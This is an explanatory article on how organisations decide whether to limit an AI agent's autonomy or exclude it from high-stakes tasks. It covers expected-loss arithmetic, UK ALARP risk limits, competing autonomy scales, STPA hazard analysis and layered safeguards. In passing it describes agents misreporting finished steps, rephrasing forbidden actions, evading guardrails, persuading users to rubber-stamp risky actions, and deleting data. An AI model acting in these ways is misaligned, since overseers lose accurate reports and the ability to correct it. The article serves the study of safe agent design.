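# When to Limit an AI Agent's Autonomy or Keep It Out of High-Stakes Work

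## What autonomy means and how engineers weigh a risk

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. Companies use agents to write and run code, answer customers, process invoices and look after computer systems. Letting an agent act without first asking a person saves time and money, but it also removes a chance for someone to stop a mistake. Developers, safety engineers and regulators therefore have to decide, task by task, how much an agent may do alone. The chemical, nuclear and aviation industries have long had methods for deciding how much risk a useful activity may carry, and much of their vocabulary applies to agents.

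### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot takes in a message and returns text. If the text is wrong, it does no harm until a reader acts on it. An agent uses the same kind of model, but its developer adds software that turns some of the model's output into actions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) describes the usual cycle. The model produces a plan, the software carries out a step (a database query, an email, a click on a web page), and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. At a workshop, Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025).

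An agent's tools determine what it can do. One agent might only be able to read files inside a sealed test environment, while another can change customer records or pay suppliers. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls this range of possible actions the agent's "action-space". An agent that controls a whole computer and browser has a very large action-space, since it can click and type anywhere a person could.

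Some systems that contain a language model are what Reid and colleagues call workflows, not agents. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance and the model only fills them in. In an agent, the model chooses the next step, so the system can handle more variety but its behaviour is harder to predict.

### Capability is not autonomy

An agent's capability is how well it performs a task, and its autonomy is how far it acts without a person's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which sets out a five-level scale, treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. They can build a highly capable agent that stops regularly for feedback, or let a much weaker one run alone on a simple, tightly defined job. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) argues that because a capability benchmark score does not measure autonomy, evaluators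 should also measure how much user involvement an agent requires.

What the agent can affect also matters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call this efficacy and rate it by how much control the agent has and how consequential its surroundings are. They contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars, and a medical system that suggests diagnoses to a physician with one that administers treatment through connected devices. Both systems in each pair could use the same model. An operator can reset a simulation after a failure, but often can't undo a failure in a hospital or a factory.

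A language model's strengths and weaknesses follow a different pattern from a person's, which is one reason to be careful about the natural tendency to give a capable agent more freedom. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical forecasting agent that analyses complex market indicators well but misreads a bar chart, taking 10,500 units for 105,000. A purchasing agent then accepts the figure and places rush orders for the materials. An average benchmark score would not reveal this weakness.

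### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe human oversight by how a person takes part in the agent's work. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody is involved while the agent works.

Most real arrangements are mixtures. IMDA lists four degrees of human involvement: a person reviews every action, approves significant steps, approves only critical ones (deleting a database, or paying more than a preset amount), or approves nothing but may audit the agent's actions afterwards. A later audit should not count as being on the loop, because it can reveal an error and lead to a correction but cannot stop the action.

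Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that more autonomy always means less frequent or weaker oversight. They therefore consider full autonomy, where an agent performs all tasks without any oversight or control, undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are limited and reliably aligned with what people want. Having a person approve an agent's decisions does not remove the risk either. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues warn that someone who has to approve many decisions must make each one quickly and so considers it less carefully.

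### Three possible decisions

An organisation can give an agent full autonomy over a task, so that the agent does the whole task alone. It can give the agent limited autonomy, so that it acts alone only on named tasks and within set bounds, and passes everything else to a person (engineers call this escalation). Or it can exclude the agent from the task.

A single deployment can contain all three. Dayos, an automation company with headquarters in Singapore, replaced its own helpdesk software with an agent that receives every internal IT request. According to IMDA's case study, Dayos first scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets, access requests and status inquiries, which make up 60% of the total, without an engineer. The employee who made the request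 confirms or disputes the result, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not touch the last 10%, which covers production deployments, security changes and changes to permissions. Dayos says it will reconsider parts of that exclusion as its safeguards prove reliable. The case study illustrates how to sort tasks, but it gives no error rates, so it is weak evidence that Dayos sorted them correctly.

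The Dayos questions cover part of what matters. Severity comes first. A poor summary of an internal meeting wastes a few minutes, while a wrong payment can lose a large sum. Frequency depends on the error rate and the number of actions the agent takes. Shavit and colleagues note that rare errors compound when success requires a long sequence of correct actions. If each step fails once in 1,000 times, independently of the others, a 100-step task goes wrong about 9.5% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 63% of the time.

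Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on who else has already relied on it. An agent can move a meeting it booked on the wrong day, but it cannot take back an email to a customer, and a mistaken contract may create obligations that remain after the mistake is corrected. Even a reversible error does lasting damage if nobody notices it in time to fix it. Agents make this more likely because they act faster than people can follow and their later steps build on earlier ones. In IMDA's example, a false inventory figure causes later steps to reorder too much or too little stock.

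The remaining feature is who bears the harm. A company that drops a review step gets the savings, but the harm may fall on a customer, a patient or a member of the public who never agreed to the change.

### Expected loss and the price of supervision

The simplest way to combine severity and frequency is to multiply them:

expected loss = probability of a failure × size of the harm

Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in 0.1% of its actions, and having a human review each action costs $5 and cuts the rate to 0.05%.

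| Cost of one error | Expected loss per action, unsupervised | Expected loss per action, supervised | Saving from supervision | Worth $5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0.20 | $0.10 | $0.10 | No |
| $10,000 | $10 | $5 | $5 | Break-even |
| $20,000 | $20 | $10 | $10 | Yes |

The break-even loss is the cost of supervision divided by the reduction in the error rate, here $5 ÷ 0.0005 = $10,000. If the agent can tell cheap errors from expensive ones beforehand, for instance by the size of a payment, it is sensible to limit its autonomy so that it acts alone when the potential loss is below $10,000 and escalates when it is above.

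The result depends heavily on how good the reviewer is. If a tired reviewer catches only one error in ten, the error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.09% and the break-even loss rises to $50,000. Supervision then looks not worth its cost for most actions, when the actual problem is how the company supervises.

### Why engineers add limits

A one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million have the same expected loss, $100. But a company can absorb the small loss many times over and might not survive the large one. The comparison is more troubling if the losses are deaths.

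The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, sets out objections to weighing costs against benefits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its 2001 account of how it makes decisions. HSE observes that this method puts no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit could justify exposing someone to almost any danger. It holds that society regards some risks as unacceptable, either because harm is too likely or because the consequences are too extreme, however unlikely they are. An average can also hide a heavy burden on a few people.

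Serious accidents are rare, so estimates of how often they happen are uncertain, and testing alone can seldom establish a very low failure rate. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. It calls for a sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with different assumptions to see whether the answer changes.

HSE's response is to divide risks into three regions. It ordinarily rules out an activity in the unacceptable region whatever its benefits. Risks in the broadly acceptable region are comparable to those people treat as trivial in daily life. Between them lies the tolerable region, where people accept a risk for the sake of a benefit on condition that those responsible assess it properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically. For risks of death, HSE gives these boundaries:

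| Boundary | Risk per year |
|---|---|
| Upper limit of tolerability for a worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| Upper limit for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them | 1 in 10,000 |
| Level below which an individual's risk is broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Upper limit for a single accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site | 1 in 5,000 |

HSE describes the figures as guidelines and says the upper limits rarely decide a case, because most industries do much better. In construction, for example, the annual death rate in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438. The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers, which is one way to account for who bears the harm. The same structure applies to AI agents, though the numbers were not meant for them. It sets a maximum risk that no benefit can justify exceeding, and a duty to keep reducing the risk below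 that maximum.

That duty is known by its initials, ALARP. It rests on a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which required an owner to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may refuse a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that, unlike an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, this test favours the precaution, which can be compulsory even if it costs more than it saves. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. HSE accepts that some accidents will happen even where an operator has met the standard.

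HSE has no formula for how much disproportion counts as gross. HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis report rules of thumb from nuclear regulation, under which costs can be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. The HSE checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Based on expected loss alone, eliminating the danger is worth £9,283. With a factor of ten, the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000.

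Applying a factor of ten in the invented example would cut the break-even loss from $10,000 to $1,000, so many more actions would require the $5 review. Whether an agent's errors justify such a factor depends on how badly they can harm people. A wrong dose of medicine would easily justify it, but a misfiled invoice probably would not.

In most workplaces this arithmetic is unnecessary, because HSE can compare an operator's precautions with recognised good practice. When a new technology has no recognised good practice of its own, as with many uses of agents, operators follow whatever good practice does apply and then compare the remaining risk with the cost of reducing it.

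### What a safety case contains

In high-hazard industries the operator sets out the reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Large British chemical sites must produce a version called a safety report. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, describes the steps some operators followed. They listed the dangerous substances, the quantities and the people nearby, and showed that existing precautions met good practice. They identified every possible major accident, chose a representative set, and estimated how likely each was and how many people it would kill or injure. Under the guidance, the operator also answers two questions, "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

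A safety case for an agent would list its tools, permissions and data, as the chemical plant's lists substances. It would identify the harmful actions those tools make possible, give evidence of how often they occur, describe the controls, and explain why the operator rejected further controls. It must also specify what the agent will be used for. A case for an agent that issues refunds of up to $50 does not cover refunds of $5,000, and it may no longer hold once somebody connects the agent to another tool.

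### Compared with what?

An error rate of 0.1% means little without a comparator, the existing way of doing the task, which has its own error rate. If staff make the same mistake in 0.3% of cases, the agent prevents two of every three errors, but if an ordinary script makes it in 0.01% of cases, the agent makes ten times as many errors as the script. (These rates are invented too.) IMDA advises that fixed workflows may serve some uses better than agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five allied agencies, adds the option of eliminating a low-value process.

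Exclusion also has drawbacks. HSE points out that banning one solvent may increase the use of a more hazardous one, and that electricity kills several people a year in Britain but saves many more through heat, light and life-support machines. Keeping an agent out of a task leaves the work with people who are sometimes slow, tired or unavailable. A fair comparison of the agent with staff must also use the same mix of cases for both. If the agent handles the easy cases and escalates the rest, the staff's error rate will rise even though they are no worse at the job.

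### Capability without a check

The safety-capability tradeoff is the useful work an organisation gives up to reduce harm, or the extra harm it accepts to get more work done. ALARP is one way to manage it. Another is constrained optimisation, which means getting as much useful work done as possible while keeping harm below a fixed ceiling. An organisation that only maximised capability would ignore both the expected loss and the ceiling. In the invented example, it would drop the $5 review whether an error cost $200 or $20 million, because it would count the expense and delay of the review but not the harm the review prevents.

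The same omission can occur in the agent's own instructions. The ASD's ACSC guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require a restart. Uptime would improve, but the system would be more vulnerable to intruders. Commercial pressure can favour such an outcome even if no one intends it. Shavit and colleagues note that automatic monitoring can double the cost of running a model, and that companies in competitive markets may cut it back to undercut one another.

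## Two proposals: forbid full autonomy, or choose a level by design

One answer to that pressure is a limit that no developer may cross. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue that nobody should build agents at the highest level of autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington instead propose that developers deliberately choose a level for each agent and that an outside body certify it.

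### Who controls the program

Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much control the model has over the steps a program takes. The table applies their five levels to an invented customer complaint.

| Level | What the model does with the complaint | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Summarises it | The whole course of the program |
| Router | Sends it down one of two preset paths, billing or technical support | What happens on each path |
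| Tool call | Picks a tool, such as an order lookup, and fills in the details | What the program does, but not how |
| Multi-step agent | Keeps choosing steps until it treats the complaint as settled | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes a new program to deal with it, and runs that program | Nothing |

The proposal to forbid full autonomy defines fully autonomous agents as "systems capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". Its table omits "beyond predefined constraints" and puts any model that creates and executes new code at the top. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) explains that ordinary coding agents write, run and debug their own scripts as they work, and install extra software when they need it, so a ban based on the table would cover a large class of existing products. Under the definition, the ban would cover only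 agents whose code can go beyond the limits their developers set, and a coding agent confined to a sealed test environment would be allowed. The definition better fits the proposal's main concern that complete freedom to write and run code could let an agent override human control.

### Fourteen values

To weigh benefits against risks, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and grouped them under 14 values. An appendix then describes each value at all five levels. These are its entries for the top level, shortened:

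| Value | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | None listed | Acts on fictional scenarios that nobody can verify or correct |
| Assistiveness | Automates complex processes completely | Makes major decisions without oversight |
| Consistency | None listed | Behaves unpredictably from run to run |
| Efficiency | Automates as much as possible | Uses resources unpredictably |
| Equity | None listed | Creates biases that nobody can detect or correct |
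| Flexibility | Connects to any system | Security boundaries break down |
| Humanlikeness | Interacts naturally | May manipulate people's trust |
| Privacy | None listed | Has unrestricted access to data and shares it |
| Relevance | Adapts fully to context | May redefine the context inappropriately |
| Safety | None listed | Has unbounded potential for harmful actions |
| Security | None listed | Could compromise a system completely |
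| Sustainability | May find breakthrough solutions | Consumes resources without limit |
| Trust | None listed | Nobody can establish that it is trustworthy |
| Truthfulness | None listed | Cannot tell truth from fiction |

These are the authors' judgements, not measurements, and several describe an unrestricted agent rather than one that writes code. For instance, access to data depends on the permissions a developer grants, and an agent that writes programs on a machine with no personal data cannot leak any.

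The table is also hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion, which finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy although six of the 14 rows list one. The conclusion may mean that the risks outweigh the benefits, but that is a weaker claim, and it could be true for some tasks and not others. The paper also mentions that robotic agents might defuse bombs or work in hazardous factories. The safety row omits this benefit at every level, even though the alternative in those jobs is to put a person in danger.

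### Does rising risk justify a ban?

The paper's central finding is that risks to people increase as users cede control, but even if it always holds, this trend alone does not justify forbidding the top level. Suppose that moving an agent up one level doubles its harmful errors, from 0.1% to 0.2% of actions, and saves $2 of staff time per action. The change still saves money overall if an error costs less than $2,000. If added risk were enough to forbid a level, it would also rule out every level above the lowest. A router is riskier than a simple processor, yet Mitchell and colleagues do not want to ban routers. They favour "semi-autonomous" systems, in which people keep some control. A ban on only the top level therefore needs a reason beyond the trend.

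Their reason is that at the first four levels, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can block it from, say, communicating with third parties. An agent that writes its own code can open security holes that no developer foresaw, and may find a way around its guardrails. If people can no longer stop it, the possible loss is unbounded, and an upper limit of the kind HSE sets would rule the agent out whatever its benefits. This is a much better argument than the one from rising risk, but it applies only to an agent that can defeat the controls around it. Whether an agent can do so is a factual question about those particular controls, and the answer may change when the developer installs a more capable model.

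The paper's historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The incident is good evidence against letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but it has little bearing on an agent that tidies up a test database.

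*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) makes the milder case that full autonomy is premature for complex real-world work at this stage of development, which better evidence could overturn. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, define a fully autonomous AI as one that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Their ban and Hugging Face's would cover different systems, because an agent could write unlimited code in pursuit of a fixed goal, or revise its goals without writing any code. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that an agent choosing between conflicting values needs only to adjust its objectives within certain boundaries, which is less than full autonomy, though it concedes that the line may be very fine.

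### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues measure how much the user takes part. They imagine one agent with the same model, tools (including web browsing and running code) and computer in every case. The user always asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Only the user's role changes. The products in the last column are the researchers' own examples, as of June 2025.

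| Level | User's role | How the work gets done | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent edit a plan and divide the work; the user can take over any part | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice on what to read; the user can request changes but cannot take over | Gemini Deep Research |
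| 4 | Approver | The agent returns only when it needs a password, a sign-off or help with a failure | Devin, a coding agent |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report; the user can read its logs or switch it off | The AI Scientist, a research system |

The example shows how they separate autonomy from capability. That separation has a limit, because a developer who lets a weak agent run alone cannot make it succeed.

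Their proposed test of autonomy blurs the distinction between capability and design because it measures both. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help, until it reaches the target. The least help it needs to get there determines its level. An agent designed to run alone, and that never asks for help, would therefore not qualify for level 5 if it did the job badly.

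They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy.

As a result, the two scales can rank the same system very differently. Devin writes and runs code, which puts it at the top of the Hugging Face table, but its user still approves important steps. An agent with a few ready-made payment tools might pay invoices all night with nobody able to intervene except by switching it off. Feng and colleagues would put that agent at level 5, while Mitchell and colleagues would call it a multi-step agent, one level below the level they would ban, even though it could lose a great deal of money.

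### How a certificate would work

An autonomy certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications and operating environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which resembles a safety case but argues that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. An outside body would then run private tests. Feng and colleagues suggest that this body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. If the results matched the case, the body would issue the certificate, and the developer would store it with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it. Otherwise, the developer would have to revise the agent or the case.

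A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, because either can change how the agent interacts with its user. The developer would then apply again, and minor changes would get a faster review.

Feng and colleagues see several uses for autonomy certificates. Evaluators could concentrate on long-term planning in agents certified at levels 4 and 5, and on how well level 2 and 3 agents ask for feedback. An engineer combining several agents could avoid a team made up entirely of level 1 agents, which would all wait for instructions, or entirely of level 5 agents, which would be difficult to steer. A certificate could also support a safety case, for instance by showing that an agent will consult its user before acting. But it could not replace a safety case, since an agent can stay at its certified level and still make terrible decisions. Feng and colleagues report no trial of the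 scheme.

### Can the top level be justified, and who decides?

Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. One possible exception they allow is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. Another is a task so complex that human intervention would make the result worse. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should always keep some control, even over a future artificial general intelligence built to tackle problems such as climate change and hunger.

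For closed environments, the disagreement is mostly about words. An agent that cannot leave its environment operates within preset constraints, so it falls outside Mitchell and colleagues' definition of what should be banned. The substantive disagreement is about complex tasks with real-world consequences. Feng and colleagues say only that it may be possible to show that human involvement does harm in such tasks, and they cite no case where anyone has shown it. Without a comparison of the agent alone and the agent with a competent reviewer on the same cases, their exception gives a developer no reason to remove the reviewer.

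They would let the developer choose the level, up to the maximum the certifier allows. At level 4, the user can also specify which actions need approval. Mitchell and colleagues call for reliable override systems and ways to verify that agents stay within limits, but do not name a body to enforce the ban. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers' needs, points out a problem with any scale built around "the user". The person working with an agent may not have chosen its level, and may not benefit from the agent or be accountable for its mistakes.

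### Tasks where an error does little harm

A ban on a whole level of autonomy also covers tasks in which mistakes do little harm or are easy to undo. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, describe an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings on an internal dashboard. It runs almost unsupervised, but it can only read outside sources, so a mistake produces a bad briefing and leaves official records intact. They consider this acceptable even under strict regulation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats reversibility as the most important property in deciding how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost".

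Mitchell and colleagues reply that individually safe steps can combine in harmful ways. This is persuasive for an agent that has full access to someone's computer and can delete files or spend money just as the owner could. It is much less persuasive for the legislation monitor, provided that software outside the agent enforces the read-only limit.

### What a level leaves out

The level of user involvement says nothing about how much damage an action can do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, make this criticism of the five user roles. The authors, who work at ExxonMobil, score what a system can do and what the company allows it to do on separate scales, and lower the second until the risk is acceptable. They describe two systems held one level below their capability:

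- One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run the whole repair alone, but a bad repair job could corrupt other systems, so a supervisor approves consequential actions.
- The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It may only give advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well.

The reasoning is sensible, though the paper does not compare outcomes at different levels, so it cannot show that these were the right ones.

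Safin and Balta keep the five roles but add five levels of agency. The top two levels separate a draft that a caseworker can amend from a filing that takes a formal appeal to reverse. They argue that in regulated work nobody can set autonomy and agency independently, since an agent that gets less human correction must also have less power to do harm. Feng and colleagues could answer that they deliberately kept the two separate, and that a certificate would record the agent's tools and environment alongside its level. That answer works for the full certificate but not for a product description that gives only "level 4".

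### Approval in name only

A person can also be formally involved but contribute nothing. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem at level 4, and warn that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. IMDA concedes that continuous oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale. This is a problem for both proposals, because a user who clicks "approve" without reading still formally has some control. Incidents in which coding agents deleted data are evidence of how often people catch dangerous actions.

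One remedy is for the agent to ask for approval only when the stakes are high. But Feng and colleagues doubt that an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential, so a fixed rule, such as a payment limit, is safer than the agent's judgement. The reviewer also needs something to check the request against. The people who caught the false missile alarm could check it against a second warning system, but a user approving an agent's plan may have only the agent's account of it.

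### Use since 2025

Some other work has adopted the five user roles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to sort companies' in-house agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied them to 30 widely used agents, relying on public documents and correspondence with developers without testing the products. They placed chat assistants mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business agents often ran at levels 3 to 5 once deployed, though people had configured them step by step. A single product could span several levels. ChatGPT Agent, for example, ranged from 2 to 4.

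The index also shows that current practice is far from certification. Staufer and colleagues found no information on third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents. Four agents that acted autonomously had no documented way to stop them, although an off-switch is the only control Feng and colleagues require at level 5.

According to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of project policies, several open-source software projects accept code written with AI help but refuse contributions from fully autonomous agents. One is llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. The volunteers who set these limits do so partly to keep out "AI slop", low-quality machine-made submissions that they would otherwise have to review. At least one project, however, has replaced a ban on AI-generated contributions with written instructions for coding agents.

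## Hazard analysis and narrower permissions for tool-using agents

Before a system is used, safety engineers search systematically for the ways it could lead to harm. This search, called a hazard analysis, looks for the actions that could do harm, which an autonomy level does not identify. Researchers have begun to apply one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to AI agents.

Older hazard analysis methods divide a machine into parts, estimate how often each part fails and combine the figures. As Leveson and Thomas explain in *STPA Handbook* (2018), this misses accidents in which no part fails. The Mars Polar Lander's software was meant to shut off the engines when sensors on the legs detected touchdown. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the movement set off the sensors, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*,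 points out that every component performed as its designers intended. An agent's tools can cause the same kind of accident. If a calendar tool returns full details and an email tool sends whatever text it receives, together they may leak a secret even though both work as intended.

### The steps of STPA

1. Name the losses. A loss is any outcome that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable, such as a death, a damaged vehicle or a leak of sensitive information.
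2. Name the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. A release of toxic gas is a hazard. The wind that carries it to a town is not, because the plant's designers cannot control the wind.
3. Draw who controls what. The diagram shows each controller (a person or a piece of software), the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. A controller acts on its own picture of the situation, which may be wrong.
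4. Find the unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, because the controller gives it when it shouldn't, because it comes too early, too late or out of order, or because it stops too soon or lasts too long.
5. Find the causes, such as absent feedback, a faulty sensor or two controllers giving conflicting commands.
6. Write requirements that prevent the unsafe actions or limit the damage.

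STPA is a worst-case method. The analyst lists unsafe actions even if they are unlikely or a safeguard already exists, so the list can include dangers with no known failure rate. Deciding which dangers are worth preventing still requires an estimate of expected loss or a fixed limit on risk.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus many more, and took less time and money. This is the developers' own account, and it predates language-model agents.

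### A calendar agent, worked through

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent has tools to list events with their details, change an event and send an email. In the paper's example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent proposes moving the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment.

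The analysis begins with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other attendees value timely notice, so a late or missing update is also a loss. The corresponding hazards are an email that contains details its recipient has no right to see and an attendee who has the wrong time.

Doshi and colleagues go from losses straight to dangerous behaviour. The handbook's fuller procedure would add a control diagram, which in this case reveals a gap. The user controls the agent by answering its question about the new time, but gets no chance to check the email. The procedure would also add a table of unsafe actions, such as this one for the notification:

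| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The agent moves the meeting and tells nobody |
| Given when it shouldn't be | The email mentions the medical appointment |
| Mistimed or out of order | The email goes out before the calendar change, which then fails |
| Wrong duration | The agent stops after notifying three of five attendees |

(A single email has no duration, so the last row treats the whole round of emails as one action.)

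The leak has several possible causes. The listing tool returns every event in full, so the appointment's title is in the model's context when it writes the email. Nothing marks the title as private, and the model may not infer that it is. Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements. Notification emails must include only essential details of the event, with no private information unless the user authorises it. Whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly notify all the other attendees.

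### From a requirement to an enforceable rule

A model may follow a requirement written in ordinary language most of the time, but nobody can prove that it always will. Doshi and colleagues therefore turn each requirement into a rule that ordinary software can check:

- A rule on data flows: an event's details are private to its attendees, anything derived from them is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient.
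- A rule on tool sequences: after each change to an event, the agent must send one email to every attendee.

Under the first rule, the appointment's details cannot go to Bob because he is not an attendee. The rule does not depend on a model recognising that a disease is a sensitive subject.

Software outside the agent would intercept each tool call and apply one of four treatments:

| Treatment | Calendar example |
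|---|---|
| Forbidden | Private data goes into an email |
| Required | Each attendee gets an email after a change |
| Automatic | The first such email to each attendee goes out without asking the user |
| Confirmed | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

Applying them requires information about what each piece of data is and what each tool can do. Doshi and colleagues propose adding labels to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. The software would block data labelled "private" from reaching any tool that can write to the outside world, and it would ask the user when a label is "unsure". Users would then get fewer approval requests.

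The developer still has to choose how strict to be, and the rules can conflict. One cautious option in the paper forbids all emails once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, so this rule would also block the notifications that the second rule requires. The paper's alternatives include hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes an email and allowing only pre-approved templates.

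Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the system using Alloy, a program that searches all possible sequences of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place. The agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people under the rules. This shows that the rules are compatible with useful work in a small model, but the test did not involve a running agent and assumed that the labels were correct. The researchers had planned but not yet built the software that would intercept real tool calls.

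The paper covers only narrow agents, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. It concludes that high-stakes settings may call for very limited autonomy "or exclusion altogether". It gives no explicit threshold, but its analysis suggests that the developer should withhold a tool if an unsafe action could cause an intolerable loss and neither a rule nor a competent reviewer can reliably stop it.

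### A safe system around an unreliable agent

In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) argue generally for putting safeguards outside the model. Critical systems have always depended on people who make mistakes. After an error, an organization can blame or retrain the person, or it can change the system so that the error is less likely or does less damage. Bellay and colleagues argue that most work on AI safety resembles retraining, and that developers should pay more attention to the system around the agent.

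One paper matches 12 common causes of human error to problems in agents. Fatigue corresponds to having more information than the agent can process, which may cause it to lose track of a safety instruction. Pressure corresponds to an agent that completes two steps of a five-step task and reports that it did all five. Its remedies include tools that reject unreasonable values, restricted languages that other software can check, and a second "critic" agent that looks for dangerous plans.

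The argument is sound within its scope, but the paper reports no experiment, and the comparison with people has limits. Relying on an agent's judgment has two weaknesses that a fixed limit on payments does not. Reid and colleagues warn of "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, so a critic agent may miss the errors it is meant to catch. Bellay and colleagues also note that an agent may rephrase a forbidden action until it no longer objects to it.

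### Why one layer may not be enough

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single layer of protection can make an agent safe, because the information needed to judge its actions becomes available at different times. In their example, a caregiver tells a care robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing anyone's rest.

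The first layer checks the plan against the instructions and rules before the robot observes its surroundings. It would reject a plan that omits the water or takes the robot through a bathroom with its camera on. The second layer uses sensor data to catch problems that even a very good first layer cannot detect. It finds that Room 15 is restricted today because of a clinical procedure, cancels that visit and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor. The third layer monitors the robot's movements as they happen.

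The second layer also sets how freely the robot may act, which tools it may use and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. It tightens these limits as conditions get worse, so the robot's autonomy depends on the situation as well as the task.

The probability that the whole system is safe is a product:

P(safe) = P(plan is acceptable) × P(conditions are acceptable, given the plan) × P(movement is safe, given both)

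If each factor is 99%, the result is about 97%. These layers guard against different dangers, so one cannot make up for another, and each has to be more reliable than the system as a whole. Three independent barriers against the same danger would do far better, since if each missed 1% of cases, only one case in a million would get past all three.

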